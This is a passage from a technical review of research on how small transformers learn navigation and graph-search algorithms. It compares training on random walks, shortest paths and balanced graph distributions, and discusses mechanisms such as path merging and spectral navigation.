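The claim that the models use different algorithms rests mainly on the layer-by-layer deletion of past direction tokens. For the Foraging model, the researchers used walks that were about to close a loop, such as

aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST,

where the next node is aa. They zeroed the vectors at NORTH, WEST and SOUTH, left EAST and all the node names alone, and checked whether the model still answered aa. With deletion at layer 1, no layer ever gets to read the three directions, so the model can't tell a closed loop from a straight line.

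For loops of 4 to 12 moves, the Foraging model's accuracy was near zero when the deletion came early and jumped to 100% when it came at layer 8 or later, so by then the model no longer needed the direction tokens. The coordinate probe also peaked at layer 8. The answer to all these problems is the first node in the sequence, but the model can't simply have been repeating that node, because early deletion would then not have lowered its accuracy.

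Accuracy followed a different curve for loops of two moves, out and back: it was already 65% with deletion at layer 1 and reached 100% at layer 2. Several attention heads in layer 1 attend to the node before last, which is the right answer whenever a walk reverses. The model therefore seems to have a quick method for reversals and a slower one for longer loops.

For the shortest-path models, the researchers deleted the directions in the input walk and measured how often the model still gave a correct path. Accuracy recovered gradually as they made the deletion at later layers. They conclude that these models follow a path-dependent algorithm, working out positions from the moves as they go. SP-Random Walk showed the same gradual recovery as SP-Hamiltonian, although its activations looked more like a grid and it generalised better. The researchers interpret this to mean that fine-tuning improved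 the representations the old algorithm uses but didn't replace the algorithm.

The jump at layer 8 is good evidence about the Foraging model. The shortest-path models' gradual curves are harder to interpret, partly because their accuracy seems to combine near and far goals, whereas Baumgartner and colleagues plotted loops of different lengths separately. If a model stopped needing the directions at layer 4 for near goals and at layer 10 for far ones, the combined curve would rise gradually even though each kind of problem had a sharp jump.

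The deletion also removes anything else that earlier layers may have stored at the direction tokens. A network that stored its coordinates there would fail the test and wrongly appear path-dependent.

The size of the disturbance also differs. The test sets three vectors to zero in a four-move loop, 15 in a Hamiltonian walk and up to 50 in the longest random walks. Baumgartner and colleagues don't describe a check that uses average activations instead of zeros.

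### Whether exploration caused the difference

Beckmann and colleagues also found that models trained on random walks through Manhattan learned much better maps than models trained on shortest paths, so the contrast isn't limited to small grids. But Baumgartner and colleagues changed several other things along with the training data, and some of those changes could explain the contrast even if exploration had no effect.

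Loss masking is probably the most important difference. The Foraging model has to predict the direction that follows each node name in a random walk, so it needs a usable position at every node. The shortest-path models never had to predict any part of their input walk, so they needed positions only when writing the answer. This alone could make them leave the input walk in a less processed form and keep using it in later layers, whatever kind of routes they trained on.

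SP-Random Walk fits this explanation. Its fine-tuning data included many random walks, but it wasn't trained to predict them, and it didn't develop the jump. However, it started from SP-Hamiltonian's parameters and trained at a tenth of the learning rate, so it may just have kept SP-Hamiltonian's method. A model trained from scratch to find shortest paths, with random walks as input, would help separate these possibilities, but the study doesn't include one.

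SP-Hamiltonian's failures may also come more from its input walks than from its optimal answers. A 4×4 grid has only 552 Hamiltonian walks, counting the two directions separately. Combined with 240 pairs of start and goal, these give about 132,000 distinct problems, ignoring names, so each problem appears several times on average in the million training examples. The Foraging model's random walks almost never repeat.

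Every input walk also had the same length, so the start and the goal always appeared at the same positions in the sequence. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position. A model trained only with the start and goal at fixed positions may fail when a longer walk shifts them, even if it has learned the grid perfectly. This would explain the 0% at other lengths and why fine-tuning on walks of varying length removed the problem.

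The random walks may not have required more spatial reasoning than the shortest-path problems. A walk that visits every node crosses 15 of the grid's 24 edges on its first visits to new nodes, so at most nine of its 120 steps can return to a known node along an unused edge. The model has to work out the node's name from geometry only on those steps. At least 96 steps repeat an edge, so the model can find the name in the earlier steps of the walk. After enough visits to a node, the earlier steps also show which directions are legal there.

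A Hamiltonian walk crosses exactly 15 edges, and the other nine never appear in the input. If a walk starts in the north-west corner and goes east, east, east, south, west, west, west, its eighth node lies directly south of its first, but the walk never crosses the edge between them. SP-Hamiltonian has to add up seven directions to give the one-move path between these nodes. Copying can't solve such problems, so by this measure the shortest-path data push the model harder to work out where things are. The algorithm that Baumgartner and colleagues call path-dependent itself computes positions, so "shortcut" is a misleading name if it suggests that the model ignores the layout.

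Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that their causal analysis focuses on the Foraging model and that they observed the brittleness of the shortest-path models but did not explain its mechanism. The error bars on their deletion curves show variation across 1,000 trials, but not how much the curves would change if the networks were retrained with other random seeds.

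There is also direct evidence that a model trained on optimal routes can build a map and use it. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mazes of 5×5 and 6×6 cells. Each input listed all the maze's connections in random order, followed by a start, a goal and the shortest path. The two models they studied solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

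Attention heads in the first layer gathered the two ends of each connection into the vector at the semicolon that followed it. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into a small number of active features, on these vectors and found features for individual connections. Switching one of these features on or off could make the model change its route as if it were in a different maze, although switching features on worked better than switching them off.

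So a model trained on optimal routes can still learn a map. But Spies and colleagues' models had an easier task than SP-Hamiltonian, because their input listed every connection and they didn't have to infer any geometry. Their result contradicts the claim that shortest paths always lead to shortcuts, but not the weaker claim that random walks make a map more likely.

The grid models also differed in how much training they received. Each had one million examples, but the Foraging model predicted about 240 million steps over two passes, while SP-Hamiltonian's twelve passes contained only about 48 million shortest-path nodes. Because the Foraging model used smaller batches, it also received more parameter updates, about 125,000 compared with 47,000 for SP-Hamiltonian.

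*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) tests how the amount of expert data affects a model's ability to predict what happens after a given action in Four Rooms, a small grid world. A model trained on 150 expert trajectories mostly ignored the action and predicted whatever the expert would usually have done. The same model trained on 300,000 trajectories from the same expert responded almost perfectly to the action it was given. A model that seems to have learned only an expert's habits may therefore need only more expert data, without any exploration.

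## The view that coverage matters, not randomness

If more expert data can replace exploration, the moves in the data may not need to be random. On this view, a network learns a general method when its training data contain enough hard cases and no shortcut predicts them well. The strongest evidence comes from Saparov and colleagues, who trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. In their main comparison, all the networks learned from correct answers and differed only in how their training graphs were generated.

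### The task and its difficulty

The network's input lists the edges of a directed acyclic graph, meaning each edge has a direction and no path returns to its starting node. The input also names a start and a goal, and the network has to output the next node on a path from the start to the goal. The edges come in random order and the nodes have random names, so the network can't infer the answer from either.

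One of the researchers' examples presents the same task as a proof. Mammals are warm-blooded, warm-blooded animals can shiver, mammals have fur, animals with fur shed, and birds are warm-blooded. Alice is a mammal, and the goal is to prove that she can shiver. As a graph, this is

mammal → warm-blooded → can shiver,

mammal → has fur → sheds,

bird → warm-blooded.

The correct next vertex is "warm-blooded". A search that goes one step from "mammal" finds both "warm-blooded" and "has fur" and can't tell which of them leads to the goal. It has to go two steps. Saparov and colleagues call this number the lookahead:

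L = min{|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|}.

P is the path from the start to the goal, the Sᵢ are the paths from the start that share no other vertex with P, and the bars stand for length in edges. In the example, P and the only side path each have two edges, so L = 2.

Lookahead is defined as a minimum because a search can succeed either by reaching the goal or by exhausting the alternatives, so a problem with a long path can still be easy. If nothing followed from having fur, the lookahead would be 1, since that branch would be a dead end. If shivering were ten steps away instead of two, the lookahead would still be 2, because the search could rule out the fur branch after two steps.

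### Naïve, star and balanced graphs

The naïve distribution generates random graphs in the obvious way. It places the vertices in a line, gives each one between one and four parents drawn at random from the vertices before it, and then picks a random start and goal. In principle, it covers every directed acyclic graph in which no vertex has more than four parents.

In practice, it produces mostly easy problems, with a lookahead of 1 or 2. A vertex's parents can come from anywhere earlier in the line, which keeps paths short. If every vertex had one parent, the last of 41 vertices would be about 4.3 steps from the first on average. A large lookahead needs two long branches from the same start, and the probability of a lookahead of L falls exponentially as L grows. The researchers describe lookaheads above 6 as "astronomically unlikely" in a sample of ten million 41-vertex graphs.

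The star distribution uses graphs of separate arms like those in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' work, with the start at the centre and the goal at the tip of one arm. Arms within a graph have the same length, and these lengths are spread evenly across graphs, so long lookaheads are common. But all the graphs have the same simple shape, in which every vertex except the start has exactly one parent. A network can therefore trace the path back from the goal without choosing between parents.

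The balanced distribution also makes every lookahead equally common and removes such regularities. The generator first chooses L and builds a chain of L edges from the start to the goal. It adds at least one other branch of about the same length from the start, so that the search has to go the full L steps. Another chain may lead into the start, which would otherwise stand out as the only vertex with no parents. The remaining vertices get random parents and children, with a preference for vertices that already have many connections, so a vertex's number of neighbours is also a weak clue.

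The researchers trained a six-layer network on each distribution, using 883 million examples per network. They generated new graphs throughout training and removed any that appeared in the test set. The network trained on naïve graphs had low accuracy at larger lookaheads, even at L = 5, which occurred in its training data. The star network did reasonably well on balanced graphs and worse on naïve ones, perhaps because vertices in naïve graphs can have several parents. The balanced network was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph, including the naïve graphs, which it had not trained on.

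The naïve network's failure at L = 5 shows that coverage requires more than a case appearing somewhere in the data. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) reports a similar result on a different task. Inputs with no supporting evidence in the training data stayed at chance accuracy, about 1 in 50, however long training went on. Inputs with little evidence improved late, if at all, so rare combinations were effectively not covered.

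Another network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 also solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, so it had learned more than a list of cases. Its method did not work for longer lookaheads.

This is a cleaner comparison than the grid experiments, because the task, the network and the number of examples stayed the same. Its main weakness is that the researchers trained only one network on each distribution, even though they saw large differences between random seeds in their other experiments.

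### How the network searches

Saparov and colleagues call the algorithm they found, in which each layer merges sets of reachable vertices, path merging. The network searches from every vertex at once, and in each layer attention copies the set of a vertex at the edge of the current range. (The network can also work backwards and store the vertices from which each one is reachable.)

On a chain of nine vertices, 1 → 2 → … → 9, the ideal version of this algorithm would store the following sets:

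| | Vertex 1 | Vertex 3 | Vertex 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| After layer 2 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| After layer 3 | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–9 |
| After layer 4 | 1–9 | 3–9 | 5–9 |

The first layer reads the edges, so each vertex's set contains its immediate successor. In layer 2, vertex 1 adds the set of vertex 2, which extends to vertex 3. In layer 3, it adds the set of vertex 3, which by then extends to 5, and in layer 4 it adds the set of vertex 5, which by then extends to 9. The reach doubles with each layer after the first, so after layer *k* it is 2^(k−1) steps. A network that followed edges one at a time would need eight layers to reach vertex 9.

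Six layers could therefore reach 32 steps, more than the largest lookahead of 20 that fits into a 41-vertex graph. The trained networks didn't use all of this capacity, and many of their merges took in a smaller set than the largest one available at that layer. For instance, vertex 1 might take in the set of vertex 2 in layer 3, and so reach only vertex 4. Smaller merges were enough to solve every training problem, so training didn't favor larger ones. This also explains why the network trained up to lookahead 12 stopped at 14 rather than 16 or 32.

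The researchers recovered this algorithm with the circuit tracing described earlier. They started with the attention weights at the final token in the last layer and marked a weight as important if setting it to zero or to a large value lowered the score of the network's answer by more than 0.4. They tested large values because some tokens attended strongly to every token except one, and the information came from the exception. Then they did the same in earlier layers, also marking weights that affected the important ones in the last layer.

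To find what information each important weight depended on, they replaced one vertex name in the input with an unused name, or deleted one token's position information, and checked whether the attention score changed. They then linked the operations from the first layer to the last and kept only those that led to the answer.

Their finding that path merging explains almost all inputs comes from a test on 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead. An input counted as explained if, for every vertex on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carried information from that vertex's token to the final position. The analysis discarded attention operations that were neither merges nor copies from vertices reachable from the start or the goal. This is one reason it could miss a second algorithm.

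### Cases that are too hard

Later work suggests that adding hard cases helps only up to a point. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to decide which pairs of nodes in a 20-node graph are connected by a path. They trained on random graphs in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. The transformers were almost perfect on new graphs of this kind, but they got almost no graph completely right when it consisted of two separate chains, or of two separate groups with every node joined to every other node in its group.

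The networks had relied partly on counting two nodes as connected if both have many neighbours. This shortcut often works on random graphs. It fails on the two groups, where all nodes have many neighbours but half of the pairs are not connected, and on the chains, where connected nodes have only one or two neighbours each.

Ye and colleagues explain the shortcut by what the network can compute. They prove that a simplified transformer with *n* layers can handle routes of up to 3ⁿ steps and no longer, assuming that its weights aren't negative. Each layer triples the reach because edges in these graphs go both ways. If each node holds information about everything within *r* steps, it can attend to any node whose surroundings overlap with its own, up to 2*r* steps away. Copying that node's information adds another *r* steps, for a total of 3*r*.

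A two-layer network can therefore find routes of up to nine steps. If the training data contain two connected nodes twelve steps apart, the route-finding method gives the wrong answer, and training can lower the loss only by strengthening the shortcut. Pairs of unconnected nodes lead training to weaken the shortcut, because it often wrongly connects them. The balance between these two kinds of pairs determines which method the network learns.

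Removing the hardest graphs from the training data fixed the problem. When the researchers trained a standard two-layer transformer only on graphs whose shortest routes all had at most nine steps, it generalised to the two chains. Removing too many graphs also did harm. A one-layer network, whose limit is three steps, did best when trained on routes of up to three steps. With a maximum of two, it failed on longer chains, and with a maximum of four, it struggled to learn the general method. Including a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

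Random generation failed in opposite ways in the two studies. Saparov and colleagues' naïve graphs contained too few hard problems, while Ye and colleagues' random graphs contained too many that the network had no way to solve. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related problem in models that write out their reasoning. When a model sees the whole chain of reasoning instead of just the current subproblem, a wrong rule may be easier to learn than the right one.

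### Why the easy cases matter

The balanced data also contain as many shallow problems as deep ones. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) argue in *The Depth Ceiling* that this mix works as an implicit curriculum, in which the network learns to search a few steps on shallow problems and then repeats the same operation on deeper ones. To test what happens without the mix, they trained each model on star graphs of a single depth and asked only for the first vertex on the path.

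A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four. Two much larger language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, reached five steps after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which the researchers couldn't fine-tune, reached seven when they gave it a few solved examples and switched off its written reasoning. The standard for success was lenient, since a model only had to do detectably better than guessing at a given depth for at least one number of branches.

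Language models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems could solve problems of up to eight steps. So the models were capable of the longer search but couldn't learn it from long problems alone. By comparison, Saparov and colleagues' tiny network searched 20 steps ahead after training on every depth from 1 to 20.

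Two theoretical results also support this view. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and Mendel (2026) analysed a simplified transformer that learns by trial and error to follow a chain through a graph, with a reward only for the correct final answer. They prove that it learns a general method if enough of the training problems are short, and that learning becomes infeasible as the share of short problems goes to zero. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that training on trees one level deep and then two levels deep is enough to produce a search that works on deeper trees, even when the model learns from its own attempts without expert demonstrations.

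### Larger graphs

Good coverage makes a general method the best way to fit the data, but training can still fail to find it. Saparov and colleagues could generate unlimited balanced graphs, but the chance of success still became vanishingly small as the graphs grew. Their networks had eight layers, enough for 128 steps by the doubling rule, so a lack of layers doesn't explain the failures.

Adding parameters didn't help either. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger networks reached a first plateau in the loss sooner, but size had no clear effect on how much more training they then needed to reach the solution. Letting the network write out its search step by step made the task easier to learn, and three or four layers were then enough. Larger graphs were still harder, though.

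Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't produce robust search. But their networks were tiny, and Xu and colleagues found some benefit from scale. The large language models easily handled numbers of branches that the small transformer could not, and they could look a few steps further ahead. When Xu and colleagues trained these models to write out a search that backtracks from the goal, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

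### What this means for exploration

Like the maze results in the previous section, these experiments contradict the strong form of the first view, that a model trained on optimal solutions will learn a shortcut. The balanced network was trained only on correct next steps, and it learned a search that works on almost any graph of the size used in training. The naïve network, trained on equally correct answers for graphs drawn more freely at random, did worse.

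Random walks, like random graphs, can include too few informative cases. On the 4×4 grid, a six-step random walk that starts in one corner ends in the opposite corner only about 2.5% of the time. Such direct trips are even rarer on larger grids, so a training set of random walks may contain very few of them, but someone designing the training set can include as many as needed.

Test sets have the same problem. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, examined the hard part of NLGraph, a benchmark of randomly generated graph problems. Its graphs have at least 26 nodes, and each possible edge is present with probability at least 0.3. The average shortest path in such a graph has at most about

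(ln 26 − 0.577) / ln(0.3 × 26) + 1/2 ≈ 1.8

edges, and the lookahead can't be longer than the path. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 99% on this benchmark, but its accuracy collapsed on graphs that Rameshkumar and colleagues built to have lookaheads in the hundreds. A model that had learned only to look two steps ahead could have done well on the benchmark.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) uses an extreme form of designed data. Ma and Sojoudi trained a two-layer transformer on one graph and one record of a depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as possible and then backs up to try the next. Only the vertex names changed between examples. The record repeatedly includes the two moves the search needs, going to an unvisited neighbour and returning from a dead end, and the changing names prevent the network from memorising particular vertices.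 Ma and Sojoudi prove that the network learns a search that works on every graph with the same number of vertices. In their experiment, it eventually chose a correct move in all 64,325 test positions from 300 random graphs.

The proof depends on the researchers fixing the first layer and parts of the second, and choosing suitable starting values for the rest. A network this constrained may need less coverage than an ordinary transformer. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves that, in its own simplified setting, sufficiently diverse data lead a transformer away from a shortcut even when that shortcut would fit the training set perfectly.

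None of these graph studies compares training on random walks with training on shortest paths. Saparov and colleagues varied the problems but kept the quality of the answers the same. Their inputs also list every edge, so the network never has to infer the graph's layout from movements through it. Exploration in the training data could still matter when the network has to infer the layout.

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of data in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*. They first trained transformers on random walks through several grid maps with blocked connections, then on shortest paths through just one of the maps. The models found over 90% of the shortest paths on the other maps, provided the paths were no longer than those in training. Coverage mattered in the second stage. With the same small number of training examples, models solved 94% of problems when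 each example had a different start-goal pair, and 82% when there were fewer pairs with up to 32 solutions each. Choosing pairs that covered more of the map also helped more than choosing more varied combinations of the same places.

Shortest paths from one map were enough to teach the models to find routes on others, but the models had already seen random walks on all the maps. They probably learned which places are connected from those walks, since the shortest paths came from only one map. In principle, Tong and colleagues didn't need random walks for this, because any set of routes that included every connection would have contained the same information.

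In the grid experiments described in the previous section, Baumgartner and colleagues gave their random walks 120 steps because they expected a walk of that length to visit all 16 nodes. Their exploratory data were therefore also designed for coverage, so the Foraging model's success fits the coverage view as well as it fits the view that exploration itself builds maps.

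## The view that the prediction task decides

The first two views are about which routes the training data should contain. On the third view, the routes matter less than what the model has to predict about them. A model learns to represent whatever it needs to predict its training tokens correctly, so random walks and shortest paths lead to different methods only when predicting them requires different information.

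More precisely, the view is that a model can treat two histories as the same if the best predictions after them are the same. In the earlier 4×4 example, a model needs to track the position for random walks, but only the direction of the goal for shortest paths with a fixed tie-breaking rule.

To test this, researchers can keep the routes the same and change only what the model predicts, or what it sees while predicting.

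### The first step on a star graph

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) reports the best-known test of this kind. It used star graphs, the graphs of separate arms described earlier. Each input listed the edges in random order, then named the centre and the tip of one arm, and the model had to write out the path between them. There is only one path, so every training example was an optimal route.

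During ordinary next-token training, the model's input contains the correct answer so far, even if the model would have written something else. This method, called teacher forcing, makes almost every node on a star graph easy to predict. Beyond the centre, each node has only one edge leading outwards, so the model can find the edge that starts at the previous node and copy its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

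The cheat doesn't work for the first step, because several edges lead out of the centre. Suppose there are five arms, each with four nodes beyond the centre. A model that guesses the arm and then follows edges predicts (1/5 + 3)/4 = 80% of the nodes correctly when it is given the correct path so far. When it has to generate the path by itself, it reaches the goal only 20% of the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly: a small GPT trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. On new graphs of the same shape with *d* arms, the models found the goal about 1/*d* of the time, as picking an arm at random would. When the researchers picked the first step at random for them, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

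The first step is hard to learn because the model has to trace the arm back from the goal, one edge at a time. If one wrong operation in this chain makes the answer wrong, partial progress doesn't lower the loss. With |C| candidate operations for each of *l* steps, there are |C|^*l* combinations to search, or 10,000 for ten candidates and four steps. The model could have learned parts of the chain from predicting the later nodes, but once it predicts them with the cheat, they provide no further training signal.

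The failure may not require the cheat. Xu and colleagues' small transformer, described in the previous section, had to predict only the first node, so it could not use the cheat, and it still failed at four steps.

### The same paths, trained differently

Bachmann and Nagarajan then had the models write the same paths in reverse, from the goal to the centre. Even models trained from scratch learned this, but the reversed task is easier. Each node has only one edge leading inwards, so the rule of following the only available edge is now correct at every step. Reversing the token order made this simple rule sufficient, so the models didn't have to learn to look ahead.

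Their other change, which is more informative, kept the labels from the training that failed, with the paths in their original order, but replaced the correct answer so far in the input with identical dummy tokens. The model therefore had to predict every node from the graph alone. In most cases, this "teacherless" training was so hard that the models couldn't fit even the training data. On some of the easier graphs, however, they learned the task and could solve new graphs, including the first step. In GPT-2 large, accuracy rose earlier for nodes closer to the goal, which suggests that the model learned to work backwards.

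Current language models may be able to solve star graphs despite these results. In his *FAQ* on the paper, Nagarajan tells readers whose favourite model solved the puzzle easily that the question is whether next-token training on demonstrations is guaranteed to teach a model a new skill. He agrees that reinforcement learning or written-out reasoning could help.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the broader conclusion that next-token prediction is at fault. He confirmed that standard training fails even on graphs with two arms and nine nodes in total, given 100 million freshly generated samples, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the failure. But small changes made the task learnable with the usual next-token labels.

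One of these changes was to hide some nodes of the correct path in the input, or replace them with random ones. Suppose the path is A, B, C, D, E, where E is the goal. To predict B, the model has to trace back from E to D, from D to C and from C to B. To predict C when B is hidden, it can trace back from E to D and from D to C, which is most of the same procedure. Hiding nodes therefore creates easier versions of the hard problem. Frydenlund argues that the task becomes learnable because of these easier versions, and that blocking the cheat is unnecessary. Like most of his changes, hiding or replacing nodes worked less well as the arms became longer or more numerous.

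His explanation also helps reconcile the star-graph failure with Saparov and colleagues' star network, which learned to search reasonably well. Their graphs had arms of many lengths, so the training data included easier versions of the problem. Frydenlund also notes that, unlike language models, their successful star networks let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. When he listed the edges of each arm in order, ordinary training succeeded on some graphs.

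The shape of the graph also affects whether models learn to plan. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) replaced star graphs with binary trees, where the path keeps branching, so the previous node doesn't reveal the next one. On these trees, models began to learn to plan with ordinary next-token training.

The same study also tested multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict later tokens as well as the next one. This worked on star graphs with two arms of five nodes and did better than next-token training on the trees. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on graphs with five arms of length five, even with four extra prediction heads. Only a model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved those graphs perfectly.

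One result doesn't fit the view that the target alone decides which algorithm a network learns. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a network can learn the first step on very large star graphs if it has memorised the graph. They trained it on a mix of examples that each gave a single edge and examples that named a tip and gave the full path to it from the centre. The path examples had the same kind of target as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment, and the network still had access to the correct path so far. The difference was that the graph was in the network's weights instead of its input.

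### Mazes with and without forks

Mazes allow a similar comparison, because a model needs to know the goal only where the route forks. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues report in a project poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, that models trained to solve mazes form world models, while models that only need to follow paths don't. Both kinds of model learned from shortest paths. If the claim is right, it counts against the exploration view, because world models formed without random walks, and only when the task required solving the maze.

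The accompanying paper, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023), describes the two models, whose inputs had the same format as in Spies and colleagues' experiment. "Hallway" learned from mazes without forks, and "jirpy" learned from varied mazes with many forks. The researchers trained linear probes to read, from a single vector just before the path began, whether there was a wall on each side of each cell. They could reconstruct almost the whole maze from jirpy's layer 2, but found no clear representation of this kind in hallway.

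The experiment does show this difference, but it can't show that the task caused it. Jirpy has 9.6 million parameters and hallway 1.2 million, and jirpy trained on more examples. The losses also differed: jirpy's counted only the path, while hallway's counted the whole input. (Restricting the loss to the path, which may have kept the grid models from forming a map, evidently doesn't always prevent one.)

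Hallway also never learned to do its own task reliably. It produced exactly the right path on only 38.3% of 6×6 mazes without forks, whereas jirpy did so on 82.4% of 6×6 mazes with forks. Hallway may lack a readable map because it was a weaker model. To settle the question, researchers would have to train the same network on both kinds of maze with the same loss.

Hallway's mistakes fit the star-graph explanation. A start in the middle of a corridor is like a star with two arms, because the model must choose a direction once and then has only one way to go. Hallway got 71.5% of first steps right, compared with 97.3% of later steps, not counting the last. Guessing among the legal moves would get at least half of the first steps right.

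Hallway also has an attention head that looks up the cells connected to the current one. That is enough to follow a corridor without collecting the whole maze in one vector. So the lack of a readable map at the start of the path doesn't mean that the model doesn't use the maze.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues didn't test whether changing jirpy's representation changes its route. Spies and colleagues ran this test on their later models and found features for single connections that the models use to choose a route. Switching features on worked better than switching them off, but in one of the two models, every attempt to switch a feature off failed because the test mazes had more connections than the model could handle. Those failures are therefore weak evidence about how the model uses its map.

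These maze experiments also can't test whether training on optimal routes matters. Spies and colleagues' mazes have no loops, so there is only one route between any two cells that doesn't double back. The models never had to choose a short route over a long one. A more useful test would compare models trained on shortest paths with models trained on other routes to the same goals.

### Distance-based algorithms from two kinds of path

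Two graph studies come close to this comparison. In *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025), two-layer transformers learned to predict shortest paths on graphs of up to 10 nodes, with the edges listed in the input. In *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (Khona, Okawa and colleagues, 2024), the model memorised one directed graph without cycles, and its training paths were chosen at random from the possible paths between a start and a goal. Both groups concluded that their models navigate by estimating which move leads closest to the goal.

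Cohen and colleagues found attention heads that attend to the edges touching the current node, and others that attend to those touching the goal. The model's vectors for edges were arranged much like the coordinates produced by spectral decomposition, a standard mathematical method. The distances between edges in the two arrangements had a correlation of 0.92.

To obtain these coordinates, first make a new graph with one node for every edge of the original, and connect two of these nodes if the original edges meet. This is called the line graph. Then compute its normalised Laplacian,

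L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix, A records which nodes of the line graph are connected, and D contains each node's number of neighbours. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each edge its coordinates. Edges that are close together in the graph tend to get similar coordinates.

Cohen and colleagues turned these observations into an algorithm that they call Spectral Line Navigation:

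1. Compute the coordinates of every edge.
2. Collect the edges that touch the current node and the edges that touch the goal.
3. Measure the distance between every edge in the first group and every edge in the second.
4. Choose the edge at the current node with the smallest distance, and move to its other end.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the path reaches the goal.

In a chain of five nodes, 1–2–3–4–5, for example, the four edges get the coordinates 1, 0.71, −0.71 and −1, in order. To go from node 2 to node 5, the algorithm compares how far edges 1–2 and 2–3 are from edge 4–5. Edge 1–2 is 2 away and edge 2–3 is 1.71 away, so the algorithm moves along the closer edge to node 3.

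This algorithm found a shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, and the transformer scored 99.42%. Similar scores don't prove that the two work the same way, especially since the researchers used one eigenvector for about 80% of graphs and added more where one wasn't enough. Better evidence comes from a prediction they made from the algorithm. A graph with 10 nodes can have up to 45 edges, so they expected a model with fewer than 45 dimensions to fail. A model with 32 dimensions did fail, while one with 64 succeeded. The smaller model could learn the task when the graphs had at most 25 edges.

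Khona and colleagues reduced their model to a single attention layer, which looked mainly at the current node and the goal. They could imitate it with an even simpler procedure:

1. Take the vector that the attention layer passes on for the current node, v(current), and the one for the goal, v(goal).
2. Add them.
3. Compute the inner product of the sum with the embedding e(x) of every node x, which measures how well the two vectors line up.
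4. Move to the node with the highest score, and repeat.

The score is

score(x) = e(x) · v(current) + e(x) · v(goal).

The first term presumably favours nodes that the current node has an edge to, since the procedure rarely makes illegal moves. The second term tends to be higher for nodes closer to the goal. The procedure succeeded on 99.8% of 500 start-goal pairs not in the training data, compared with 99.6% for the model. More than three quarters of the procedure's paths were identical to the model's.

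Cohen and colleagues describe the two algorithms as very similar, although one measures distances between edges and the other between nodes. The models learned them from different kinds of path, but both had to write a route to a named goal. This fits the view that the prediction task decides which algorithm a model learns. The evidence is limited because Khona and colleagues' paths always reach the goal and can never go back, unlike exploratory random walks.

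The prediction target also doesn't fully explain why Khona and colleagues' model preferred shorter paths than the typical ones between the same nodes. In a row of four nodes, with an edge from each node to every later one, two of the four paths from node 1 to node 4 go to node 2 first. If all four paths are equally likely in training, the best guess for the first move is node 2, while the direct move to node 4 is right only a quarter of the time. A perfect predictor would therefore often take a longer route. The preference for short paths seems to come from the network's inductive bias, or from how it approximates distance.

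### Walks that must end at a fixed point

The random walks with a fixed endpoint test the same view on exploratory data. Transformers trained on them represent the walker's position and the number of steps taken, which together determine the best prediction.

Those transformers were trained on three versions of the walk, which differed in their endpoints and in the probabilities of the next move. After the first attention layer, well-trained models of different versions had almost the same internal geometry, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The differences appeared later. For one pair of versions, the similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.43 after the next part of the network, the MLP. If the target determined every part of the network, the geometry should have differed after the attention layer too.

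The networks therefore built much the same coordinates for different targets, then used them to compute different predictions. The target seems to shape the last stages of the computation more than the first. This makes sense for walks on the same kind of grid, where position helps with every version of the task.

### Predicting the model's own next state

If the prediction task is what matters, changing it should lead to a different method even when the data stay exactly the same. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an extra training objective. Let h(t) be the transformer's final vector at token t, from which it predicts the next token. A small additional network f has to predict the following vector from this one and the next token, x(t+1):

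ĥ(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t+1)).

The total loss is

next-token loss + a × (error in ĥ) + b × (KL divergence between the token predictions from h and from ĥ),

where a and b set the weight of the two new terms. The researchers can also apply f several times in a row and penalise errors further ahead. They discard f after training, so the transformer runs as usual.

On a grid, for example, a vector that contains the current position makes this objective easy to satisfy. If the next move is east, f only has to shift the position by one. A path-dependent algorithm may instead leave the earlier moves at their own tokens and look them up each time it uses them. Then h(t) doesn't contain enough information to predict h(t+1), and the loss is higher.

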